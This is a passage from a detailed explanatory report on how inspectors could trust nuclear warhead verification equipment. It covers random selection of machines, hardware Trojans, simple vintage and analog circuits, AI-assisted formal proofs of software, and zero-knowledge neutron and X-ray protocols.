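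Taking apart more than four copies would hardly help. The host's best chance of cheating undetected is 28 per cent if the inspector examines one copy, 17.5 per cent with two, 13 per cent with three, and 10 per cent with five or more. It does not fall further because a host that alters only one of the ten copies always has a one-in-ten chance that the inspector will choose that copy for use. Lowering that chance to 1 per cent would take a hundred copies.

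A hundred complete machines, each with a germanium crystal and a bank of neutron tubes, would be very expensive. MacArthur and colleagues therefore propose selecting modules at random instead of whole machines. They describe a neutron detector made of six plastic slabs that the two sides could assemble on site, so that an inspector could take home a single slab. Small modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to transport, although very small ones are also easier to lose track of. The two sides would need a separate pool for every kind of module that could falsify the result, because a host could cheat by altering only one kind.

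### If the examination misses something

The figure of 11 per cent assumes a perfect examination. If the inspector's laboratory has only an even chance of noticing the alteration in each altered copy, the host's best choice is to alter four copies, and its chance of success rises to about 18 per cent. If the laboratory notices only one alteration in ten, the host does best to alter every copy. It then succeeds if the laboratory misses the alteration in all four copies it examines, which has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

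Even these figures overstate the inspector's chances, because they treat the four examinations as independent. A host would probably alter each copy in the same way, and a laboratory that misses the alteration once is likely to miss it again. If the host knows of an alteration that the laboratory cannot detect at all, it can make that alteration in all ten copies and succeed every time. A fault in the shared design, or in a batch of chips that both sides bought, would also be in every copy.

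The value of random selection therefore depends on the examination that follows. MacArthur and colleagues thought in 2010 that an inspector with enough time and access could completely reverse engineer the hardware and software, working out exactly what the finished machine does. This is more plausible for a slab of plastic than for a modern chip. Tolk suggests buying all the processors and memory chips for the inspection programme at once, preferably from a single production lot, so that inspectors have fewer differences to explain.

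### Keeping hold of the chosen machine

A host could also leave all ten copies unaltered until the inspector has chosen, and then alter the one that will measure the warhead. The four copies in the laboratory would pass every test. The host would succeed if it got past the seals and cameras without leaving a trace. If it had a one-in-five chance of doing so, this method would work almost twice as often as tampering before the draw.

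Alternatively, the host could alter all ten and replace the inspector's four with unaltered ones before they left the country. MacArthur and colleagues therefore give both sides custody duties. The host has to guard the machine from certification until the inspection, to be sure that it still reveals no secrets. The inspector has to keep track of the same machine from selection onward, and of the other copies until they reach the inspector's laboratory. MacArthur and colleagues think tracking will be especially hard with a large machine in a host's building many miles from the border.

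If Vavrek and colleagues are right that a state can defeat most existing seals, a machine that spends months in storage after selection is hardly safer than one the inspector had no chance to choose. The inspector could shorten that time by choosing the machine on the morning of the inspection and watching it until the measurement was over. The laboratory would then examine the other copies only after the warhead had passed or failed. That examination could still expose cheating, but the treaty would need a rule on whether to repeat every measurement made with that batch of machines.

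### Trying it out

Britain and the United States have been able to practise more realistically than Britain and Norway, because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange secret weapon information. If a barrier fails in one of their exercises, the secret reaches only people who may lawfully see it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, describes the first 15 years of this work in a joint report with Britain. In a 2008 exercise at Burghfield, the British warhead assembly plant, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore did the information barrier's job by hand.

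A workshop on equipment authentication followed in 2009. Participants found several of the technologies they discussed less useful than they had expected.

The two countries put authentication procedures into practice at Burghfield in November 2011. They played two fictional nuclear powers and had spent about 18 months negotiating an agreement and preparing for the visit. The host dismantled a detailed mock-up of a weapon, with real fissile material and simulated explosives, while inspectors monitored the work. The teams surrounded the work area with cameras, seals and radiation detectors, and used enclosures designed to reveal tampering with the monitoring equipment. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the exercise drew attention to the "conflict inherent" in trying to preserve both the host's certification and the inspector's authentication of the same equipment.

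That result is useful because it comes from an operating weapons plant and from allies who had strong reasons to help each other. They responded by trying joint development. In 2013 they began designing a radiation portal monitor, a gate that detects small amounts of fissile material passing through it, and made simultaneous certification and authentication one of the project's two main aims. They planned to demonstrate the monitor in a nuclear weapons facility. A portal is probably an easier case than a warhead measurement, since it is used largely to confirm that nobody is removing plutonium or uranium that should stay inside.

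The arithmetic most needs a measured rate at which a laboratory finds deliberate alterations. To estimate it, one team could secretly rig some of a set of machines and another could try to identify them. Britain and Norway excluded cheating from their 2008 and 2009 exercises, and the National Nuclear Security Administration does not list a test of this kind among the aims of the 2011 exercise. MacArthur and colleagues observed in 2012 that people often invoke random selection without understanding how it would work in practice, and that nobody had fully explored how much extra confidence it adds for its cost.

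## Hardware and software simple enough to inspect

An inspector's laboratory will find alterations hardest to recognise in a modern chip, and most designs use a chip to determine whether the light turns red or green.

### What a laboratory can see in a chip

The chips in an information barrier are likely to contain millions of components only about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Kowitt and colleagues point out that this is far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. An electron microscope can show finer detail, but a laboratory checking one transistor every second would need about 32 years for a chip with a billion of them. Automation would cut that time enormously, but the laboratory would still have to find a handful of altered transistors among a billion.

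The laboratory also needs to know what the chip should look like. In *Trusted Processor*, engineers from Sandia and from VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that a buyer cannot learn this from the available documents, because they do not show how the maker arranged the silicon (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007).

Some alterations don't change a chip's visible layout. Manufacturers make transistors by adding traces of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon, and the choice of dopant determines how each region conducts. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* describes a hidden switch, or hardware Trojan, made only by changing the dopant in existing transistors. Every wiring layer looks correct, so the altered chip can pass a detailed optical inspection and even a comparison with a "golden chip", a reference copy that the inspector trusts. When the paper appeared,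 nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside a laboratory.

However, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) detected the alteration with an electron microscope and with a focused ion beam, after stripping a chip down to the contacts just above the silicon. The chip was made for the experiment, so they knew what they were looking for.

This kind of examination destroys the chip, so the laboratory can use it only on spare copies. Becker (2013), presenting the dopant attack, also asked where a golden chip would come from. Two governments that distrust each other might not find a factory they both trust to make one.

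An inspector might therefore find a particular alteration in a particular chip, but can hardly conclude that a modern chip has not been altered at all. The alternative is to build the machine from simpler parts, so that there is less to check.

### A purpose-built processor

Kryukov and colleagues wanted a processor designed from the start to be inspected. Earlier systems filtered secrets out of the detector data before analysing it, but it was hard to remove enough without losing the evidence. Their "trusted processor" would analyse all the data and release only the result. This should make the result more reliable, but it puts every secret and every opportunity to cheat in one device.

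They divided the problem of hidden switches into two parts, a mechanism in the machine that can change the result and a hidden channel for triggering it. An inspector who cannot find the mechanism may still be able to cut it off from its operator. The machine would sit in a shielded case with tamper detectors, and a noise source could drown out any frequencies the inspector suspected. These measures would work against a switch triggered by a radio signal, but not against one triggered by the radiation data.

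Most of the other design rules make the machine easier to inspect. The circuit boards have only two layers, so an inspector can follow every track without X-rays. The case comes apart in sections, and test probes can reach each module without anyone moving the ones next to it. The builders would buy chips on the open market from several makers. The chips would support boundary scan, a standard that lets a tester check a finished board through extra circuits at the chips' pins.

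The processor chip was harder to choose. Kryukov and colleagues rejected ready-made computer modules because these need an operating system and have multilayer boards. An ordinary microprocessor would need support chips with many functions the machine would never use. Programmable logic, in which engineers define the circuits themselves, would be easier to check but slow to develop. The team preferred a digital signal processor, a chip specialised for streams of measurements. It connects directly to memory, and its slow external clock gives off less radio noise.

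These rules let the inspector examine almost everything except the inside of that chip. The chip had to perform at least 100 million calculations a second, and no chip that fast is simple enough to check transistor by transistor. Boundary scan would mainly test the connections between chips.

Kryukov and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf hardware was unsuitable and that the machine needed specialised development. That is sensible for the boards and the case, but a custom chip could be worse than a bought one, because if the two governments ordered their own, a saboteur at the factory would know exactly what it was for. Kryukov and colleagues described requirements but gave no results from a finished machine.

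### Chips older than the problem

Some of the Russians who saw American equipment in the early 2000s were unimpressed by its green light. One said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, as Alexander Glaser of Princeton University recalls in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). Glaser attributes this reaction to the complexity of the machines. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) compares the processors in several of these machines. One megahertz (MHz) is a million clock cycles a second.

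| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| American six-attribute machine | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| British-Norwegian barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Princeton's first prototype (2015) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton's second prototype | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in programs |

Princeton's first prototype shows how easily a design becomes complex. Kütt and Glaser tried to keep it simple and used open-source software, but the processor and the board were still proprietary. For their second prototype, they used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s.

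They give two reasons for trusting such old hardware. A processor this slow has little spare capacity for hidden functions, and a manufacturer in 1980 would have had no reason to build in a switch for cheating a warhead inspection, since nobody had yet specified the machine that would use the chip.

The 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. A laboratory could check them all in about 70 minutes at one per second. Enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs of the silicon, and one project built a working copy from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think there may be no other microprocessor that is better understood at this level.

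The device compares an item with a template. A sodium iodide crystal detects gamma rays, and two added circuit cards supply the detector's high voltage and turn each pulse into a number from 0 to 255. The computer collects 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. It then finds a gamma line from thorium welding rods placed around the crystal and uses that line to correct the energy scale.

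Finally, the program merges the 256 channels into 12 broad bins. With *M*ᵢ counts in bin *i* for the item and *T*ᵢ for the template, it calculates

χ² = Σᵢ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

If the item is genuine and the two spectra differ only by chance, each bin adds about 1, so the total should be around 12. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100, which they call arbitrary. Treaty negotiators would have to choose the limit, allowing for differences in age and manufacture between warheads of the same type.

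Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of χ² values were clearly separate. The spectra were also practically as good as those from a modern commercial system. These results show that a 1 MHz processor is fast enough for the job. The test used no plutonium or uranium, so it is not evidence about warheads, and nobody tried to rig the machine.

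The prototype stops after a fixed number of counts, so its running time would reveal the strength of the source. A later version could show its result after a fixed time, as Kryukov and colleagues required of their machine.

*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) proposed storing the secret template on punched cards. Two people can count the cards in a deck and watch someone burn them, which is harder to do with the contents of a memory chip.

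The argument from age works only if the chip is old. Factories still make the 6502, and a state could put a modern chip in a package with a 1983 date on it. A modern chip of the same size could hold a faithful copy of the 6502 and a great deal of hidden circuitry. Kütt and Glaser left this problem for later work, but suggested that an inspector could establish the age or origin of the parts directly, or use a high-resolution X-ray microscope to compare them with the known 6502 circuit.

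The comparison seems more promising, because an inspector who has checked the whole circuit no longer needs to know how old the chip is. The 6502 uses 8-micrometre technology, which is 160 times the scale of 50 nanometres. An image of the wiring would not show a change of dopant, so the laboratory would still have to strip down some of the chips. It could spare them, since the current manufacturer estimates that ten billion may have been made. Either side could buy a few hundred from unconnected sellers without saying why.

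Parts of the machine other than the 6502 could also cause a false reading. A commercial converter turns pulses into numbers, a ready-made module supplies the high voltage, and the Apple IIe contains memory chips. Kütt and Glaser suggest replacing the high-voltage module with separate components and the Apple with a simpler computer built only for this purpose.

### A circuit with no program

Glaser offered the vintage machine as a benchmark and asked whether anyone could make something simpler or defeat it. Kowitt and colleagues took up the first challenge in 2026. They argue that an old computer makes authentication easier, but that the inspector still has to check its program and whatever else it has stored. Their barrier has no processor or program and consists of about 500 components such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors, many of them cheap types that any electronics supplier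 sells. An inspector can X-ray each component, cut it open or test it on a bench.

The circuit works as follows:

1. When the neutron generator finishes a pulse, a steady current starts to charge a capacitor. Its voltage rises evenly and serves as a clock.
2. Two comparators, which switch when a voltage passes a set level, mark the beginning and end of the agreed time window. The operators set them to within 10 billionths of a second by turning small adjustable resistors.
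3. An amplifier with 15 components receives the raw detector pulses. Outside the window it shorts them to ground, and inside it passes them on.
4. The next stage accepts only pulses of the height that neutrons produce in the detector, which removes most of the gamma rays.
5. A chain of 16 two-state circuits counts the remaining pulses and shows the total in binary on a row of LEDs.

The operator starts and stops the count with a switch and times it with a stopwatch.

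Kowitt and colleagues tested the circuit at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The "genuine" item was a 0.7-millimetre foil of highly enriched uranium (91.7 per cent uranium-235) behind a second uranium foil that masked the item's composition. The fake was a 2-millimetre plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. A plastic disc in the fake matched the hydrogen in the genuine item's case.

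The first window ran from 54 to 58 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the neutron pulse, when the arriving neutrons had an energy at which uranium-235 absorbs them strongly. The second ran from 95 to 105 microseconds, when they had an energy at which neither uranium isotope has an absorption peak. The ratio of the first count rate to the second falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The second window also guards against a fake made of something that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

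| Day and target | Count in first window | Count in second window | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September, enriched | 326 in 720 seconds | 1,022 in 840 seconds | 0.372 ± 0.024 |
| 2 September, enriched | 707 in 1,571 seconds | 1,182 in 960 seconds | 0.366 ± 0.017 |
| 4 September, enriched | 2,321 in 4,424 seconds | 3,713 in 2,645 seconds | 0.374 ± 0.010 |
| 4 September, depleted | 1,383 in 2,207 seconds | 2,918 in 2,243 seconds | 0.482 ± 0.016 |

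The three runs with enriched uranium give a combined ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. The fake's ratio differs from that by six standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in a billion trials. Ratios from a digital recorder agreed with the circuit's within their uncertainties.

The result is convincing, but the targets were easy to tell apart because the enriched foil was nearly all uranium-235 and the fake had almost none. Counting took more than four hours in total. If the fake had a ratio halfway between the two, the same counts would give a difference of only about three standard deviations, and getting back to six standard deviations would take about four times as long.

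The table leaves out 3 September, when the generator was unstable. Count rates for the same set-up varied by more than 15 per cent in a single day, and the raw ratios for the two materials moved closer together, to about 0.39 and 0.45. Kowitt and colleagues corrected the figures by using a digital recorder to count the total number of pulses, the kind of instrument they were trying to avoid. They plan to make this correction with analog parts instead.

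A host could also cheat by deliberately changing the generator's output. The circuit counts the two windows one after the other, so the ratio is meaningful only if the output stays the same. If the host secretly lowered the output by 23 per cent while the circuit counted the first window, the ratio for depleted uranium would fall from 0.482 to 0.372. The LEDs would then show what the inspector expected, even if all 500 components were genuine. Measuring both windows at once, which Kowitt and colleagues suggest as an improvement, would prevent this and correct for drift.

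They acknowledge several other gaps. They had no plutonium to test, although they expect the method to work on it with different time windows. They did not try fakes that match a warhead's materials but not its shape, and their flat targets were much simpler than a real weapon part. They also did not measure how far the adjustable resistors drift over time.

Kowitt and colleagues showed that the circuit can trace the outline of an absorption peak in tungsten by moving a narrow window across the peak. This technique could help expose fakes with the wrong shape, because a peak's outline depends on the material's thickness. It would lengthen the inspection roughly in proportion to the number of windows.

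Analog parts can also be tampered with. Someone could substitute a component at the factory or in transit, and Kowitt and colleagues leave open how the two sides would establish where the parts came from. But a laboratory can examine 500 parts in a reasonable time, and a fake transistor with a microchip inside should look wrong under X-rays. The experts Kowitt and colleagues consulted recommended larger components and boards with at most two layers, as Kryukov and colleagues had in 2007.

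This simplicity limits flexibility, since changing the measurement can mean rebuilding the circuit. A fixed circuit suits a treaty that specifies a single measurement, and it gives a cheat less to adjust. But it can only count, so a barrier that must calculate isotopic ratios from overlapping gamma lines, as the Trilateral machine did, will almost certainly need a program.

### Checking the program

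The simplest way to make a program trustworthy is to publish it and keep it short. Kryukov and colleagues claimed that with full documentation an inspector cannot miss a hidden switch in software, because each line of assembly language corresponds to one processor command. This claim is too optimistic for a long program, where an inspector can read the lines that form a switch and not recognise it. It is more believable for the vintage machine, whose whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes. Fifty ordinary punched cards would hold it, and Kütt and Glaser are considering using cards for the program as well as the template.

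The inspector can read the published program but also has to confirm that the machine contains it. The usual method is a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file gives a different number. Vavrek and colleagues warn that a machine can be rigged even if the hash of its main program is correct. The host can leave the program alone and change a setting that determines which library of supporting code the computer loads. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked centrifuges, similarly replaced a library in the Siemens software that controlled them.

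An inspector could hash every file, but the detector's own firmware and hardware would remain unchecked. A rigged machine that calculates its own hashes can also report the values the inspector expects. It would be safer to remove the memory chip and read it with equipment the inspector trusts, before the machine has held any secrets.

A matching hash doesn't show that the agreed program is free of hidden switches. A formal proof can come much closer. It demonstrates mathematically, in steps a computer can check, that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Random tests will almost certainly miss a switch that makes the program show the wrong light for one input in a trillion, but that switch would make it impossible to prove that the program always shows the right light.

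Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a compiler, took about three person-years. A barrier program is much smaller, but few people had the necessary skills.

AI has reduced the work that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude started from existing tests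 that feed random inputs to the libraries, and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test programs crash. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

That is roughly 33 lines of proof for each instruction. The vintage machine's 4,000 bytes might contain 2,000 instructions, so a proof at the same ratio would take fewer than 70,000 lines. The comparison is rough because an inspection requires proof of more than the absence of crashes. The inspector wants proof that the light is green only when the data pass the agreed test, and the host wants proof that the secret data affect nothing leaving the machine except through that light.

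AI-written proofs suit two parties that distrust each other, because neither has to trust the AI. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. A host could use its own AI to prove the barrier's program correct, and the inspector could check the proof at home on its own computers.

Proofs can also apply to the finished binary code, as Anthropic's do. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for a program on x86, the processor family in most personal computers, and notes that this approach removes the need to trust the compiler. With such a proof, Britain and Norway could have used the more readable Ada version of their barrier's software without trusting its compiler.

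But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification can be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing the specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs take little effort to produce. If a fault like the peak-fitting discrepancies in the British-Norwegian barrier lies in the agreed method, a proof would show only that the program carries out that faulty method exactly.

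A proof about code does not show that the chip running it works correctly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out that Anthropic's guarantees hold for a mathematical model of a computer. The model specifies what each instruction should do, and the proof assumes that the real processor does the same. A chip with the wrong dopant in a few transistors may behave differently. The machine's indicator light could then show the wrong result, even if the theorem is true of the model and the machine contains exactly the program that both sides checked.

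The 6502 could narrow this gap because its full circuit is public. The two sides could in principle prove the program correct on a model that includes every transistor, which would replace the assumption about instructions with one about the physical parts. The inspector would still have to open some of the chips to check that they match the model.

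## Measurements that never record the secret

If a measurement never recorded anything secret, the inspector could see the raw result and take the detector home. Groups at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to develop such a measurement.

### Marbles and buckets

The Princeton group took its idea from cryptography. A proof is zero-knowledge if it convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues use marbles to explain a physical version in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), a volume of workshop papers from the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management.

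Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him what it is. If each cup holds 37, she puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, out of Bob's sight, because 63 and 37 make 100. Bob then decides which cup she should empty into which bucket, and counts 100 marbles in each. He could have predicted this result before the game began, because he would have counted 100 whatever number the cups shared, so he learns nothing about that number from the count.

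If Alice is cheating, one cup might hold 37 marbles and the other 30. She can prepare buckets with 63 and 70, but Bob chooses which cup goes with which bucket. Half the time he chooses the pairing she planned for and counts 100 twice. Otherwise he counts 107 and 93. Her chance of getting through five rounds is 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent.

### Topping up the detectors

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, replaced the cups with warheads and the marbles with neutrons. A generator fires 14 million electronvolt (MeV) neutrons through the item at an array of detectors. The number that reach each detector depends on what is in the way, so the array would normally record something like an X-ray image of the weapon. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with the complement of the expected count.

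The detector has to store this preload and add the new neutrons to it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser and colleagues imagined electronic detectors that started from a random value and kept only a few binary digits of the count. A detector that counted from 0 to 7 and then started again would show 1 if its preload was 5 and the measurement added 4. They later switched to bubble detectors, which have no electronics to rig. These are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil into a visible bubble, which stays in place. Squeezing the gel for about ten minutes turns the bubbles back into droplets.

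The procedure, which Glaser and colleagues set out in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), has these main steps:

1. The two sides bring a reference warhead, which the inspector accepts as genuine, and the warhead to be checked. Both are in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a count, *N*max, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
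3. The inspector announces the orientation of the containers and the detector positions to use.
4. The host works out the expected count at each position and, in private, preloads two identical sets of detectors with the difference between that count and *N*max. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
5. The inspector chooses which set to use with which warhead.
6. The generator irradiates both warheads, and the two sides count the bubbles.

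The table shows an invented example with three detectors and an *N*max of 1,000. The fake has a lighter material in the middle, so more neutrons get through.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons counted through a genuine warhead | 400 | 250 | 400 |
| Preload | 600 | 750 | 600 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons counted through the fake | 400 | 350 | 400 |
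| Total for the fake | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

Random counts of about 1,000 have a standard deviation of about 32, so the count in the fake's central detector is three standard deviations too high. To hide this, the host could prepare a special set of detectors for the fake, with 650 bubbles in the central one instead of 750. But if the inspector gives that set to the reference warhead, the reference's central detector will show 900 and the fake's will show 1,100.

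The preloads also have to vary at random. Suppose the host put exactly 600 bubbles in the left-hand detector every time. The total would still average 1,000, but all its variation would come from the 400 neutrons that passed through the warhead. Its standard deviation would be √400, or 20, and an inspector who saw many results could calculate the secret count from that spread. If the host preloads the detectors with a neutron source instead, the preload has a variance of about 600. The two variances then add up to 1,000, a standard deviation of about 32, whatever is in the container.

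With more warheads, the host has worse odds. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider *n* items, one of which is the reference. Let β be the chance that a mismatch between an item and its preload passes the test. A host that makes all the other items fake, with preloads to match, escapes detection with a probability of at most

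1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

For ten items and a β of 0.1, this is 19 per cent. A second round with new preloads and a new random choice would cut it to under 4 per cent. Preparing more tubes of gel is much easier than building another ten machines for the inspector to choose from.

### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They represented the reference warhead with a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, and placed a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They preloaded the detectors for the reference pattern and then measured an identical pattern and four altered ones. Each exposure took about four minutes, and they added up ten exposures of each pattern, for an *N*max of 1,191 bubbles.

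Their test statistic is of the chi-squared type, so with seven detectors it should be about 7 if the item is genuine.

| Pattern | Test statistic | Chance of a result at least this high from a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
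| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method easily caught the first three fakes. The last was borderline, because an inspector who rejected every result that unusual would also reject about one genuine item in 77. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test for differences this small. The part of the statistic due to a real difference grows in proportion to the number of bubbles, so doubling the count should make the result much clearer.

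The experiment shows that preloading works and that a genuine item gives a flat result. It used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, and it did not test whether a host could get around the inspector's random choice.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. The Princeton group simulated the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. An *N*max of 1,000 was enough to detect that all its tungsten had been replaced with lead. According to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management paper, a 95 per cent chance of detecting the replacement of only 7 per cent of the tungsten might require 32,000 counts. At the rate of the cube experiment, that would take nearly 18 hours for each orientation.

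### Hiding the reading with a foil

Imaging with 14 MeV neutrons also distinguishes poorly between isotopes. A host could replace highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium of the same shape, and the neutron image would hardly change. The Princeton group proposed using lower-energy neutrons and adding detectors at the side to pick up neutrons from fission. The MIT group chose a measurement that depends directly on the isotope.

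*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method it calls physical encryption. A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at its own set of exact energies, so the beam comes out weaker at those energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the remaining X-rays at those energies and re-emits them, and the detectors measure only these re-emitted X-rays. Thick lead shields the detectors from radiation coming directly from the warhead.

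In a simplified example, each millimetre of uranium in the warhead halves the beam at one of these energies, and the glow is proportional to the foil's thickness. A 1-millimetre warhead part with a 2-millimetre foil then gives the same reading as a 2-millimetre part with a 4-millimetre foil, so an inspector who doesn't know the foil's thickness can't work out the part's thickness. But if the same foil stays in place when the two sides replace the reference warhead with another, any change in the reading must come from the warhead.

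In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested this with depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. They made the fakes by replacing some or all of the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. The table shows how much each item's uranium signal differed from the genuine reference's.

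| Item | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Thin genuine item, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| Thin fake, all lead | 7.9 |
| Same fake, measured again | 9.8 |
| Thick fake, all lead | 10.7 |
| Thick fake, half lead | 4.6 |

An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have caught every fake and cleared the genuine item. A threshold of five, which Vavrek and colleagues suggest for a treaty that gives high priority to avoiding false accusations, would have missed the fake that was half lead. The genuine item's difference of 1.7 standard deviations came mainly from day-to-day changes in the beam.

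Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are much thicker than the test objects, and weapons-grade uranium and plutonium give weaker signals, so the thickest plutonium design the researchers considered would need about 13,000 times as much exposure. They estimate that a dedicated facility with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors, costing about $5 million, could cut the time to between 15 minutes and five hours for each orientation.

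In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slow neutrons instead of X-rays and put a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam, much like the foil used with the analog circuit of 2026. Their stand-in for a plutonium pit was a cylinder of molybdenum with some tungsten at one end. Five-minute measurements exposed cylinders with the wrong proportions of the two metals. A box of the right materials passed when the beam went straight through it, but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. The genuine cylinder passed at all three angles. The host has to supply a new filter for each angle, because otherwise the inspector could compare the readings and learn about the shape.

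Slow neutrons hardly penetrate the explosives around a pit, so for now this method works only after workers have taken the warhead apart. An inspector would therefore have to know that the pit came from that warhead. If the beam always went through the centre, a hollow sphere of the same thickness but a different radius would give the same reading as the pit at every angle, so Engel and Danagoulian suggest moving the item sideways at random as well as turning it.

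Both MIT teams acknowledge that the foil methods are not zero-knowledge. The inspector sees a whole spectrum, and readings at several energies can together reveal more than a single reading does. In the simplified example, suppose each millimetre of uranium halves the beam at one energy and cuts it to a quarter at another. The ratio of the two readings then depends only on the thickness of the warhead part, because the foil affects both equally. Vavrek and colleagues' solution is to put extra plates of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that the inspector can calculate only the combined thickness of the plates and the part. They left the plates out of their experiment to get a stronger signal.

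### A neural network from China

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a protocol in April 2025 that uses AI to tell warheads from decoys. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the protocol builds on an earlier proposal by Chinese and American scientists. GlobalSpec's *China develops world's first nuclear warhead detector to identify decoys* calls it a verification scheme for a "Deep Learning Algorithm Based on Interactive Zero Knowledge Protocol". The team ran millions of computer simulations and said it could not publish classified data on real warheads.

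The team had to train the network on sensitive data, stop it from leaking designs, and persuade other countries, especially the United States, to accept it. Hiverlab's *China Launches First AI Nuke Detector for Warhead Verification* reports that the team claims in its paper to have solved only the first of these problems.

The third may be the hardest. A neural network runs on a computer, so the inspector would again have to check a chip and a program. Reading the program would not be enough, because the network's output also depends on a large set of numbers learned in training. A host that trained the network could hide in those numbers a rule for accepting one particular fake, which it could not do with a tube of bubbles.

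### When an honest host makes a mistake

Princeton's protocol reveals information about the warhead unless everything matches. If an honest host accidentally swapped the left and centre detectors from the first table, the left position would show 1,150 bubbles (750 + 400) and the centre would show 850 (600 + 250). The inspector would learn that 150 more neutrons get through the left of the warhead than through the centre. An information barrier that found the same mismatch would show only a red light.

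The Princeton group sees this leak partly as an advantage, because it gives the host another reason not to cheat. But the host also has to be careful, because even an honest inspection could leak information. A panel at Sandia reviewed the protocol in 2014, and *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) lists several ways this could happen. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its internal edges appear as pairs of high and low counts. If the generator produces too few neutrons, the preloads begin to show.

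For example, if the generator's output is 10 per cent low, the three totals will average 960, 975 and 960. They fall short of 1,000 by 40, 25 and 40, a tenth of each secret count. Random variation would hide these shortfalls in a single measurement, since an error of 31 bubbles in the total becomes an error of 310 in the estimated count. Averaging a hundred measurements with the same fault would reduce that error to about 31 and give the inspector a rough image of the warhead.

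The host could shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. The statistical test doesn't depend on where each detector was, and the inspector would no longer get an image. Marleau and colleagues think this could solve much of the problem, although the spread of the counts might still reveal something. The host could also check the results first and withhold any that seem wrong, but that would undermine the inspector's random choice, because a cheating host could withhold the results that exposed it.

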